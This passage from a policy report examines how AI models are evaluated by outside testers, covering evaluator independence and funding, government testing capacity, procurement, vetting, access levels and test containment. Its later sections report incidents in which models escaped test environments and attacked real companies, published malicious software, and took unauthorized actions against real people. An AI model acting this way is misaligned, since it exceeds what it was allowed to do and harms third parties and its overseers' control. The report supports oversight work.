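A second evaluator could reduce the problem by reading the unredacted report and telling the public whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions. METR did something close to this for Anthropic in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It drew on both the full and redacted drafts of the company's report, so it could judge the redactions as well as the argument. Nobody with the same access has publicly done the same for METR's own assessment. Such a review would take a few people perhaps a week, although Anthropic would have to trust them with its secrets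 too.

### Can an evaluator paid by the developer be independent?

The argument that it cannot has five premises:

1. The developer chooses the evaluator and decides whether to hire it again.
2. The evaluator wants to keep the income.
3. Harsh findings make another contract less likely.
4. An evaluator that expects this will soften its work, perhaps without noticing.
5. Readers cannot detect the softening or correct for it.

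If all five are true, readers have no good reason to treat a paid evaluator's reassurance as independent.

The first premise describes the usual arrangement, including Anthropic's choice of Accenture. A contract could change this arrangement, for example by setting a fixed term that the developer cannot cancel. Whether the second premise holds depends on the evaluator's size, because a firm with one large client has much more to lose from a client leaving than a firm with many.

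There is some evidence against the third. METR criticized Anthropic in May and got better access in August, which suggests that at least one developer saw some value in a critic. But METR wasn't paid, and one case is weak evidence for a general rule. Developers can also choose other evaluators, and nobody publishes a list of those they have quietly stopped working with.

The fourth premise is probably true of many people, with or without a fee. Wijk and colleagues took no money from OpenAI and still admitted that concern about future access had affected their drafting. This weakens the conclusion, because the argument against payment applies almost as well to free access. If dependence on the developer rules out independence, then METR and most government institutes are not independent either. It makes more sense to ask how much a particular tie is likely to distort a particular finding.

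That depends heavily on the fifth premise. If a paid evaluator publishes a jailbreak, anyone with access to the model can try it, so it doesn't matter who paid. Readers can't check a judgment that a company's safety culture is sound, or a conclusion that rests on redacted evidence. Embedded evaluators will produce many findings that readers can't check, so the argument is strongest against embedded evaluation, which Anthropic has chosen to fund.

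A fee also casts more doubt on reassuring reports than on damning ones. Suppose 30 of 100 models have a serious problem and an evaluator finds 24 of them. If it reports everything it finds, it passes 76 models, and six of those (8%) have a serious problem. If it plays down half of its serious findings, it passes 88 models, and 18 of those (20%) have one. The 12 problems it still reports are real, and readers may take them even more seriously because the evaluator had a reason to keep quiet.

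### Accenture's other business

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The letter's minimum conditions match the AI Evaluator Forum's rules on ownership, other business and payments tied to findings.

Under the letter's conditions, Anthropic could pay Accenture for evaluations as long as the amount did not depend on the results. The condition about other business is harder to meet.

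In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that it and Accenture were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help other firms adopt its model Claude. About 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. If one in ten of them spent a year on Claude projects that brought in $200,000 each, which are invented but modest figures, Accenture would earn $600 million. That is three times Anthropic's yearly share of the planned investment in evaluation, even if the whole share went to Accenture. An evaluator's finding that Claude is unsafe would hurt this consulting business, so on these figures Accenture would have more reason to protect Claude's reputation than to protect its evaluation contract.

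Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). This makes Accenture less likely to favour Anthropic over OpenAI. But Accenture still shares Anthropic's interest in businesses buying AI, and it would have the same conflict if it became OpenAI's evaluator.

Anthropic's public defence deals with the fee. The company itself said that a different system of funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. It has said less about the consulting business. Neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict, Accenture referred NPR to those releases, and Anthropic did not respond. Anthropic presented Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI as an advantage. That is fair, since the knowledge could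 help Faculty design realistic tests, but it comes from the same work that creates the conflict.

Accenture could reduce the conflict without giving up either business by putting Faculty's evaluators under separate management, keeping their pay independent of Claude sales and letting an outside board approve their reports. This would still not meet the letter's condition, because Accenture as a whole would continue to profit from Claude. Financial auditing offers a stricter precedent. Companies pay their own auditors, but since 2002 US law has barred auditors of listed companies from selling many consulting services to the same clients.

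### Pooled and public funding

Some evaluators want developers to pay for evaluations. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation, as they would in larger, established industries, and describes a conflict-of-interest policy to go with it. This makes practical sense because donations depend on a small group of funders, and an evaluator that cannot charge for its work will struggle to hire when demand rises. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs "a viable business model".

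Under pooled funding, each developer would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to its revenue or computing power, and a board that the developers did not control would assign and pay the evaluators. This would remove the first premise of the argument against paid evaluators, and much of the third, because a developer unhappy with a report could not end the evaluator's income.

A pool could also afford spare capacity. In the earlier example, four developers shared one retained team, and a developer with an emergency had a 42% chance of finding the team already in use. With a second team, the developer would find neither free only if at least two of the other three were testing at once, which has a probability of about 7%. Each useful day would cost $4,500, half what a developer would pay for its own team.

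The difficulty then is who controls the board. If the developers appoint its members, they regain much of the influence they gave up. If a few large evaluators dominate it, the result may be what Nadella warned about. Public funding avoids some of these problems but exposes evaluators to political pressure and budget cuts, and a government that pays for testing may want a say in what gets published.

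Neither kind of funding gives an evaluator a right of access to a company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power." He said changing this would take legal mandates for outside evaluations, including rules on how extensive they should be. The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it.

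A developer that wants more credible evaluations could act now by paying several years of fees in advance to an independent trustee, who would choose the evaluator and release the money whatever the reports concluded. The developer would still control access, but it could no longer punish a harsh report by withholding the next payment.

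## How governments add testing capacity

Governments can pay for testing without taking money from developers, and a legislature can give testers a legal right to access that METR or SecureBio would have to negotiate for. A government can add testing capacity by using its own staff, buying testing, authorizing others to test, or obtaining access for testers. The times below are rough estimates based on recent cases.

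| Action | Fastest route | Slower route |
|---|---|---|
| Test with its own staff | Borrow people from other agencies: weeks | Hire and train evaluators: months |
| Buy testing | Order work under an existing contract: days | Hold a new competition: one to several months |
| Authorize others | Recognize an evaluator that is already working: days to weeks | Set up a scheme with published criteria: months |
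| Obtain access | Use a signed agreement: days | Pass a law: often years |

Governments pay for more hours of expert work only when they hire their own staff or buy testing services. Authorization gives an evaluator official standing and access gives it a model to test, but neither supplies staff.

### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a testing process and a framework for access. President Trump signed it on June 2, 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had shown a jump in AI models' ability to hack on their own.

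The testing process measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities with classified benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). The agencies set a threshold, and the director of the NSA decides which models reach it and count as "covered frontier models". The process does not cover biology or the risk that a model will act against its developer's intentions.

The access framework is voluntary. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

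Thirty days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, just enough for the 20 business days that AEF-1 describes as often necessary. But 30 days is the maximum, and a developer can take part while offering only five. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to its first customers 27 days after announcing its alarm about the model, so even if the government had received access on the day of the announcement, it would have had slightly less than the full 30 days.

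An executive order cannot appropriate money, so the agencies had to find evaluators within their existing budgets. Trump told the government's personnel office to hire more cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force program. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the program started in December and had hired only ten people by June.

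### The American center's staff and agreements

CAISI leads the government's unclassified testing. It is now officially called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump told agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the center's priorities, so the center's remit covers more areas than the NSA's benchmarks do.

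Voluntary standing agreements allow CAISI to test models before release, but they don't give it more people to do the testing. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and it has renegotiated its earlier partnerships.

The think tank IFP puts CAISI's operating budget at about $15 million, made up of a $10 million appropriation for 2026 and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, and adds allowances for overheads, contractors and computing. These figures can be used to estimate roughly how many staff different budgets could support.

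| Annual budget | What it represents | Staff it could support |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2026 appropriation alone | 22 |
| $15 million | Appropriation plus loan | 33 |
| $27 million | White House request for 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for all of CAISI's assigned tasks | 185 |

Not all of these people would be evaluators. CAISI also writes guidelines, works on international standards and briefs other agencies.

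IFP lists several ways to add capacity before Congress approves more money. Other agencies can lend staff to CAISI or buy evaluations from it, and the Commerce Department has a fund for one-time expenses that could pay for a surge. IFP considers these staff loans and purchases too piecemeal to support even a limited version of CAISI. They could still help for a few weeks if the borrowed staff already know how to evaluate models.

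Congress has been slower. In July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte proposed raising CAISI's funding to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying it wasn't possible to know exactly what the center would need, according to FedScoop. The panel's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported it.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping its leaders. Collin Burns was forced out four days into the job in April, according to a letter from Representative Ro Khanna to the Commerce Department (Khanna, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. In October, the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Those three make up about a tenth of CAISI's staff of about 30 and are probably among its most experienced people.

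Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften CAISI's findings to suit the industry, while others thought that being closer to Trump could bring it more money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that CAISI's responsibilities are not set in law, so a larger budget might not give it the authority to do its job.

AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the center had stopped publishing its research by November. In June, officials had reportedly ordered a pause in public reports on models, although two more came out in July. The government can still use an unpublished evaluation, but hospitals, banks and other companies can't consult it when deciding whether to use a model.

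### Authorizing others to test

In 2025, the US institute authorized Scale AI to help it develop tests and to run them for developers. Developers could choose whether to take part and whether to share the results with the government.

Little seems to have come of Scale's official approval. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive. After that, Scale could hardly meet the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for independence. CAISI's July 2026 report on a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, lists only CAISI's own tests and the developer's published results as sources. CAISI may still sign agreements with private evaluators, but the Scale case suggests that official approval alone does not add much testing.

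The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research and development centers. These non-profit organizations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term contracts. The Defense Department would designate some of them as outside assessors of the testing under Executive Order 14409, because the NSA currently both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

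These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money because their contracts restrict work for outside clients. They are one of the few places where the government could find experienced people quickly, though cybersecurity experience differs from experience in drawing out a model's full ability.

The Federation accepts that an extra assessor would add time but considers the delay manageable. If a developer gives the government the full 30 days, or about 21 working days, and an outside center spends ten of them checking the agencies' results after testing, the agencies have only 11 left for the tests themselves. If the center instead checks the benchmarks and scoring methods before any model arrives, it might need only a day or two at the end. This would miss some errors specific to one model, but it would be a much better use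 of a short window.

The six AI companies' pledge to use an outside auditor or evaluator is part of a wider voluntary accord, which they signed at the White House on September 29, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use.
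2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The outsider's main task is therefore to audit the company's controls rather than to evaluate capabilities. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common auditor or a single testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and method.

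The accord increases demand for evaluators without adding any. METR spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic's research in the fall. If each of the six companies wanted three evaluators for that long, the work would take 990 person-days a year. Four or five full-time people could do that if the companies spread out their requests, but the companies would need 18 if they all wanted their audits at the same time.

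### The United Kingdom

UK AISI is much larger than its American counterpart, CAISI. The Associated Press reported that CAISI's annual appropriation is about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. This is consistent with UK AISI's own figure of £66 million a year. UK AISI also reports a technical staff of more than 100. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match UK AISI's share of total government spending.

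With a staff of that size, UK AISI can work on several kinds of test at once and reassign some people when an urgent request arrives. It still could not finish its work on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-5.5, at least partly because of the developer's schedule, which a larger budget would not have changed.

UK AISI also pays outsiders. It has sponsored Gray Swan's contest, offered bounties for new evaluations and hired specialist firms, including Faculty, which now leads Accenture's work at Anthropic. Contractors can begin quickly once they have a contract and suitable tests, but a research grant may take a year to produce a test that anyone can use.

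Inspect, UK AISI's free tool for running AI evaluations, may have added more capacity than any of these contracts. Other organizations can write tests for it. CAISI ran a science benchmark in Inspect and rebuilt a hacking benchmark in it for its GLM-5.2 report. When two institutes use the same tool, engineers at one can run the other's tests without building a new harness.

### The European Union

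The EU relies more on contractors. In 2025, the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, divided into six parts. A consortium led by FAR.AI, a California research non-profit, won a three-year contract for the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The contractors' work includes building threat models and evaluations for the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose AI.

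Divided evenly, €9 million over three years would come to about €500,000 a year for each of the six parts. That might pay for two or three specialists and some computing, which would leave few spare staff for a surge. The contract is useful because the Commission has already chosen the experts and agreed on their terms. If it allows urgent orders, the experts can begin without a new competition, although they may have to stop building tests in order to run them.

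The EU also has stronger legal powers than the United States or the United Kingdom. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model on the EU market, evaluate it, appoint independent experts to help, and fine a developer that refuses. But the procedure takes time and works best for models that are already on the market. If a developer were in a hurry to launch, the Commission would get results before release only if the developer offered access voluntarily.

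The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's requirements. Developers that sign its chapter on safety agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to testing the models themselves. There are two main exceptions:

- The developer can show that the model is as safe as, or safer than, one that has already passed an assessment.
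- The developer looked early for a qualified evaluator but could not find one. It then has to take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search for evaluators, and describes another 20 as enough for most evaluations. Together these would take eight weeks, more than twice the 18 business days between OpenAI's alarm about Astra and the model's first release. A developer therefore has to find its evaluators before it knows whether there will be an emergency.

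Under the second exception, a developer can follow the Code and still release a model that no outsider has tested if every qualified organization is busy. The Commission had a good reason to include the exception, because without it a handful of small organizations could delay any launch by being unavailable. But the Commission should ask for evidence that the developer offered a fair fee and enough time for the evaluation.

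### Buying testing at short notice

A government can take longer to buy a test than the evaluator takes to run it. Public procurement rules require open competition and minimum bidding periods to prevent favouritism and overpayment.

| Route | United States | United Kingdom | EU member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary open competition | Usually 15 days' notice, then 30 days for bids | Usually 25 days for electronic bids | 35 days for bids, or 30 if electronic |
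| Urgent competition | Can be shorter for commercial services | 10 days | 15 days |
| Direct award without competition | "Unusual and compelling" urgency, normally for a year at most | Extreme and unavoidable urgency | Extreme urgency that the buyer could not foresee |

These limits cover only part of the process. Officials also need time to write the specification, compare bids and deal with complaints. EU governments normally have to wait at least ten more days between choosing a winner and signing the contract.

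A framework contract avoids most of the delay of a new procurement. The government holds one competition in advance and agrees on prices and terms with one or more suppliers, usually without promising a fixed amount of work. When it needs a test, it sends a call-off order that names the model, the task and the deadline. Work can begin within days if the framework has only one supplier, but officials may have to hold a short competition if it has several. British and EU frameworks normally last no more than four years, after which the government has to hold a new competition to replace them.

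Small purchases can also be quick. A US agency can buy many services worth up to $15,000 without seeking competing bids. At the earlier rate of $1,500 per person per day, that pays for ten person-days, or two evaluators for one working week. This could cover a retest of a single safeguard, but a full evaluation of 60 person-days would cost $90,000 and require a longer purchasing process.

Officials may struggle to justify emergency purchases when demand for testing surges. EU and UK rules generally allow them only if the government neither caused the urgency nor could have foreseen it. Developers now release powerful models every few weeks, so a company that lost out could reasonably argue that the government should have expected one. Awarding a contract without competition is easier to defend after something like the attack on Hugging Face, but the government must still negotiate price,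 scope and protection from liability with evaluators.

### A foreign open-weight model appears overnight

All of these purchasing routes would be too slow for a government that started looking for evaluators on the day a dangerous model was released. In the summer of 2026, there were two good tests of what the institutes could do without advance access.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, seven days after the model's release.

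Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how well models can turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks. It did not achieve the most serious kind of attack in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. If the tasks are typical, Kimi K3's true success rate on such attacks is probably below about 7%, so seven days were enough to show that it was well behind the best models.

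The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, but the result means Kimi K3 can break into some small, poorly protected systems once someone gives it a way in.

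This gave network defenders useful information four days before the planned release of the weights. But the assessment covered only hacking, and the institutes ran a limited set of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Testing a model on its developer's servers may also let the developer see private test questions and use them to train its next model. The following month, according to Khanna's letter, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet.

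CAISI took longer with GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese developer, Z.ai. The weights came out on June 16, and CAISI finished its report 22 days later. It published the report on July 17 (CAISI, 2026).

The extra time allowed a much broader assessment. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered mathematics, science, software engineering, hacking, resistance to planted instructions and refusals of dangerous requests. The center downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers, which kept its private questions away from Z.ai. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set up the model correctly.

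CAISI's testing still had important gaps. It measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were accurate. It also didn't test a version with the trained refusals removed, although anyone with the weights can make one. Small differences between scores also deserve some caution, because GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in this report and 24% in the joint report two weeks later.

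Several other organizations could probably produce some findings within a week. These are estimates, and they assume that the organizations have staff free.

| Tester | What it could test in a week | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and CAISI | Hacking, and some safeguards | Few staff for everything else |
| SecureBio | Biology knowledge and refusals | Somebody has to pay, and private questions are safer once the weights are out |
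| Gray Swan | Known attacks on AI agents | Somebody has to pay |
| NSA | Hacking, with classified benchmarks | The public may never see the results |
| EU AI Office and its contractors | Risks for which they have finished tests | Urgent work has to fit the contract |

Anyone else can test the model too, because its weights are public. Agarwal (2026) published a private audit, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, on August 10, 25 days after the release. It covered honesty, persuasion and misalignment, which the institutes' first report had left out. An audit from a little-known firm needs checking before a government acts on it, and other testers can do this by repeating the work on the same weights.

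The computing is cheap. Britain's AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that one long attack on the simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten attempts with GLM-5.2 would therefore cost less than an evaluator's daily fee. A government that wants broader results in the first week should spend on specialists, finished tests and servers ready to run the weights.

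A government also gets some warning before open-weight models become dangerous. AISI found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It cautions that open-weight developers may take longer to match the more recent jumps by Mythos and GPT-5.5. When a closed model crosses a danger threshold, a government can assume it has perhaps four months to sign framework contracts and prepare its tests before an open-weight model does the same.

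## Vetting evaluators and giving them secure access

Even with contracts signed and tests prepared, somebody has to decide who may use a dangerous model. They must judge whether each tester can do the work and whether the developer can trust that person with the model and with whatever they find.

### Competence and trust

The Frontier Model Forum treats expertise and "security readiness" as separate requirements, and expects evaluators to show that they can handle privileged access before they get it. Many people meet only one requirement. A top scorer in one of Gray Swan's contests has proved they can break models, but a developer may know little else about that person. A defence contractor with a security clearance may never have tested a model.

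The times below are rough estimates.

| Evidence | Question it answers | Time to gather |
|---|---|---|
| Published evaluations and references | Competence | Hours to a day |
| Trial on a model with a known flaw | Competence | A day |
| Identity check | Trust | Minutes to a day |
| Declaration of conflicts of interest | Trust | Hours to days |
| Confidentiality agreement | Trust, in part | Hours if standard, weeks if negotiated |
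| Review of the evaluator's security and test set-up | Both | Days to weeks |
| Security clearance | Trust | Usually months |

A trial helps most with newcomers who have published nothing. Suppose a developer gives each candidate eight hours with an old model that has a flaw good testers find in four hours on average and weak testers in 40. If both search at a constant rate, a good tester finds it 86% of the time and a weak one 18%. If half the candidates are good, 83% of those who find the flaw will be good testers.

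An identity check is quick but only establishes who someone is. A confidentiality agreement gives the developer a legal claim after a leak but cannot undo the leak. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, recommend screening staff and assessing the evaluator's own security before granting access. Their report, for the British defence think tank RUSI, also describes OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which vets security researchers before giving them more permissive models. Such a scheme could also serve as a register of people to call on when demand surges, but OpenAI's covers only cybersecurity.

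Security clearances take the longest. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor any application for a US clearance. In late 2024, official averages were about eight months for a first Top Secret clearance and four to five months for a Secret one. Agencies can sometimes grant an interim clearance sooner. In Britain, the routine Security Check usually takes weeks, and Developed Vetting, for people who regularly handle top secret material, takes months.

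Most urgent tests don't require a security clearance. An unreleased model is normally a trade secret, not a state secret, so the developer decides who sees it. Testers need a clearance when the test uses classified material, as the NSA's cyber benchmarks do.

Export rules can exclude someone who passes every other check. Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export to that person's country, even if it happens inside the United States. The controls cover some technical information about dangerous pathogens and hacking tools, although published research is generally exempt. Getting a licence can take weeks or months. Many evaluators work in Britain, and many specialists in the United States are foreign nationals, so developers should get legal advice before an emergency.

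### Who counts as a "trusted partner"?

Executive Order 14409 lets developers give "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure, early access to the most capable models. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the order sets no public criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can properly assess whether an organization qualifies. It proposes that NIST publish function-based criteria after consulting the directors of the NSA and CISA. These would presumably depend on why a partner needs the model and how well the partner can protect it, rather than on the partner's size or connections.

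The status is mainly for organizations that would use a model to defend themselves, but a testing firm that wanted it would have the same problem. The firm couldn't prepare because it can't read the requirements, and during a surge it would have to wait for officials to decide.

Officials' one good reason for secrecy is that a hostile applicant could use published criteria to look acceptable. That justifies hiding how they detect a false identity, but not whether a partner needs a separate network or cleared staff.

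### Three levels of access

Vetting someone is easier once the developer has decided what the person will be able to do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into use of the model, information about it and time, and combines these into three levels.

| Level | Use of the model | Information | Time | Suitable for |
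|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Ask questions and read answers and reasoning, including from versions without refusals | System prompt, outline of training topics, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also train the model further and see the probabilities behind its answers | Also the methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
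| AL3 (white-box) | Also inspect and change the model's internal workings | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Large jumps where the release depends on the results |

Deeper access helps evaluators avoid missing a dangerous ability. Evaluators who can only ask the model questions may never find the one that reveals the ability, but training the model further can sometimes bring it out. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is already within reach for leading developers. They consider AL3 more speculative because they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

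GPT-6 Astra seems to fit the description of a model that needs AL3, since its capabilities had jumped and its release depended on test results. SecureBio had four days with it, 16 fewer than even AL1 requires. The levels are a reasonable goal for planned testing, but almost every evaluation in a surge would have too little time to meet them.

For urgent work, the three parts are more useful separately. Charnock and colleagues suggest choosing from them, and note that the choices affect each other. A thousand pages of documentation would be of little use in a four-day test because nobody would have time to read them. Seeing the probabilities behind a model's answers could save time because evaluators would need fewer repeated runs to get a precise score. The saving may be smaller for models that reason before answering, since their reasoning can differ from run to run.

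The labels can also cause confusion. Hurel and colleagues use them but leave out the time requirement, and they put the model's raw reasoning and system prompt in AL2, whereas the original paper puts both in AL1. An evaluator promised "AL1 access" might therefore find that it cannot see the reasoning. A contract should list what the evaluator will get and use the level only as shorthand.

### The Access–Risk Matrix

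Hurel and colleagues compare kinds of access with the security problems each could cause. Their Access–Risk Matrix rates each combination as high, medium or low. These are some of the ratings:

| What the evaluator can reach | Theft of the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen login details | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
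| Internal workings, read only | High | Medium | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Internal workings, with changes | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| The developer's test data and results | Not rated | Medium | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Tools and network connections | Not rated | Medium | Not rated | Not rated | High |

"High" means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, not that an attack is likely. The highest ratings overall go to access that lets people change the model, because someone could remove its safeguards or hide a flaw in it.

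The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. The project had 39 expert contributors and was supported by Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get. The matrix is still a useful checklist for a developer who has an hour to decide on precautions, as long as the developer doesn't add up the ratings as if they were measurements.

Some precautions take little effort. Accounts can expire automatically on the last day of the test, and testers can log in with hardware keys, which are harder to steal than passwords. The developer can also keep the model on its own servers instead of sending out copies. In February 2023, Meta sent copies of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, but the full model still ended up on a public file-sharing network, and Meta had no way to get the copies back.

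### Two urgent tests

Suppose a developer wants to know within four days whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The evaluators need the version customers will get, a version without refusals, and the model's reasoning behind its answers. They also need to know which biology topics the developer left out of the training data, so they can tell whether the model lacks knowledge or is withholding it. Apart from the time allowed, this roughly matches AL1.

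According to the matrix, the high risks are that testers learn how to get past the safeguards and that the developer's test results leak. Model theft is a medium risk because testers can query the model without having a copy. The developer should therefore focus on the testers and their notes. Named accounts, a short list of readers and a ban on local copies would take an hour or two to set up. Evaluators who are already vetted could start the same day.

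For an urgent hacking test, the evaluators again need a version of the model without refusals, but this time the model acts as an agent, with tools and a simulated network to attack. The matrix rates tools and network connections as high for access that outlasts the test and medium for bypassing safeguards. It has no rating for accidental exposure or real-world harm.

A developer that relied on the matrix alone would cancel the testers' accounts on time but might never check whether the simulated network was connected to the real one. Hurel and colleagues deliberately focused on harm that people cause or allow, and said little about models that misbehave. In the few months after they published in May 2026, it became clear that this gap mattered.

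### When the test reaches the real world

In 2026, models from four developers broke into real organizations during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Irregular had built all the test environments. Three of the incidents were at Google, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, and the others were at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

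The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies meant that they had it. In one scenario, the made-up target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another scenario, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

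Anthropic and Irregular did not know about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in late July. The fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, also took place in a test that Irregular built, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Irregular's staff knew how to design realistic hacking tests, but they could not keep the tests contained. Vetting therefore has to assess containment separately, and a reputation for finding flaws in other people's systems is poor evidence that an evaluator can contain its own tests.

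Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had checked the fictional name but missed the little-known real website. The company typically has 48 to 72 hours to finish an evaluation involving thousands of simulations. Irregular does not blame the deadline for the mistake, but such a short deadline leaves little time to look for errors.

Reading transcripts afterwards would have been a poor way to catch the problem. In its first review, Anthropic found that six of 141,006 runs had broken into real systems. Someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Trying to open an outside website from the test machine takes a minute and would probably have exposed the fault before the first run.

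Anthropic's and Irregular's own lists of lessons suggest what a developer should ask an evaluator to demonstrate:

- The test machines cannot reach the internet, or can reach only sites that both sides have approved.
- No made-up company or web address matches a real one on the day of the test.
- The instructions tell the model which systems it may attack and what to do if it reaches a real one.
- Someone watches the network traffic during the test and can stop it.
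- Both sides have signed the same short description of the set-up.

An evaluator with a finished test environment could probably demonstrate all this in half a day. Irregular's environment and the internet around it both changed over time, so the developer has to repeat the checks before each test instead of relying on an earlier certificate, which would not cover websites registered since then.

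In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called keeping models off the internet a matter of "basic control measures". Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, thought the field probably needed new best practices. Mittelsteadt seems right about these cases, since Irregular itself believes better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most of them.

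Fredrikson's point applies better to the UK AISI. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organizations during one of the institute's own cyber tests. The institute had deliberately given them internet access so they could download tools as a real attacker would. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute told the agents which networks they could attack but not how they could use the internet. Of the 19 unauthorized actions the institute identified, two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 was part of the incident.

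A large government institute is about as well vetted as an evaluator can be, and it still had an incident. But its security monitoring noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity about an hour later, whereas Irregular's fault lasted for months. No evaluator can guarantee that a capable agent will never leave its test, so vetting should give as much weight to how quickly an evaluator would notice an escape as to how well it prevents one.

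Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests, according to a person who spoke to Semafor. This is the right precaution for now, but real attackers use the internet, so a sealed test may understate what a model can do. Evaluators can recover some of the realism by copying common tools into the sealed network beforehand.

The incidents also weaken the case for vetting an evaluator once on behalf of every developer, because four developers had relied on the same supplier and the same kind of fault affected all of them. Shared vetting would still save a lot of time in a surge, and it works well for identity and background checks, which don't change from client to client. But each developer should check the containment of its own test.

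### Handling dangerous findings

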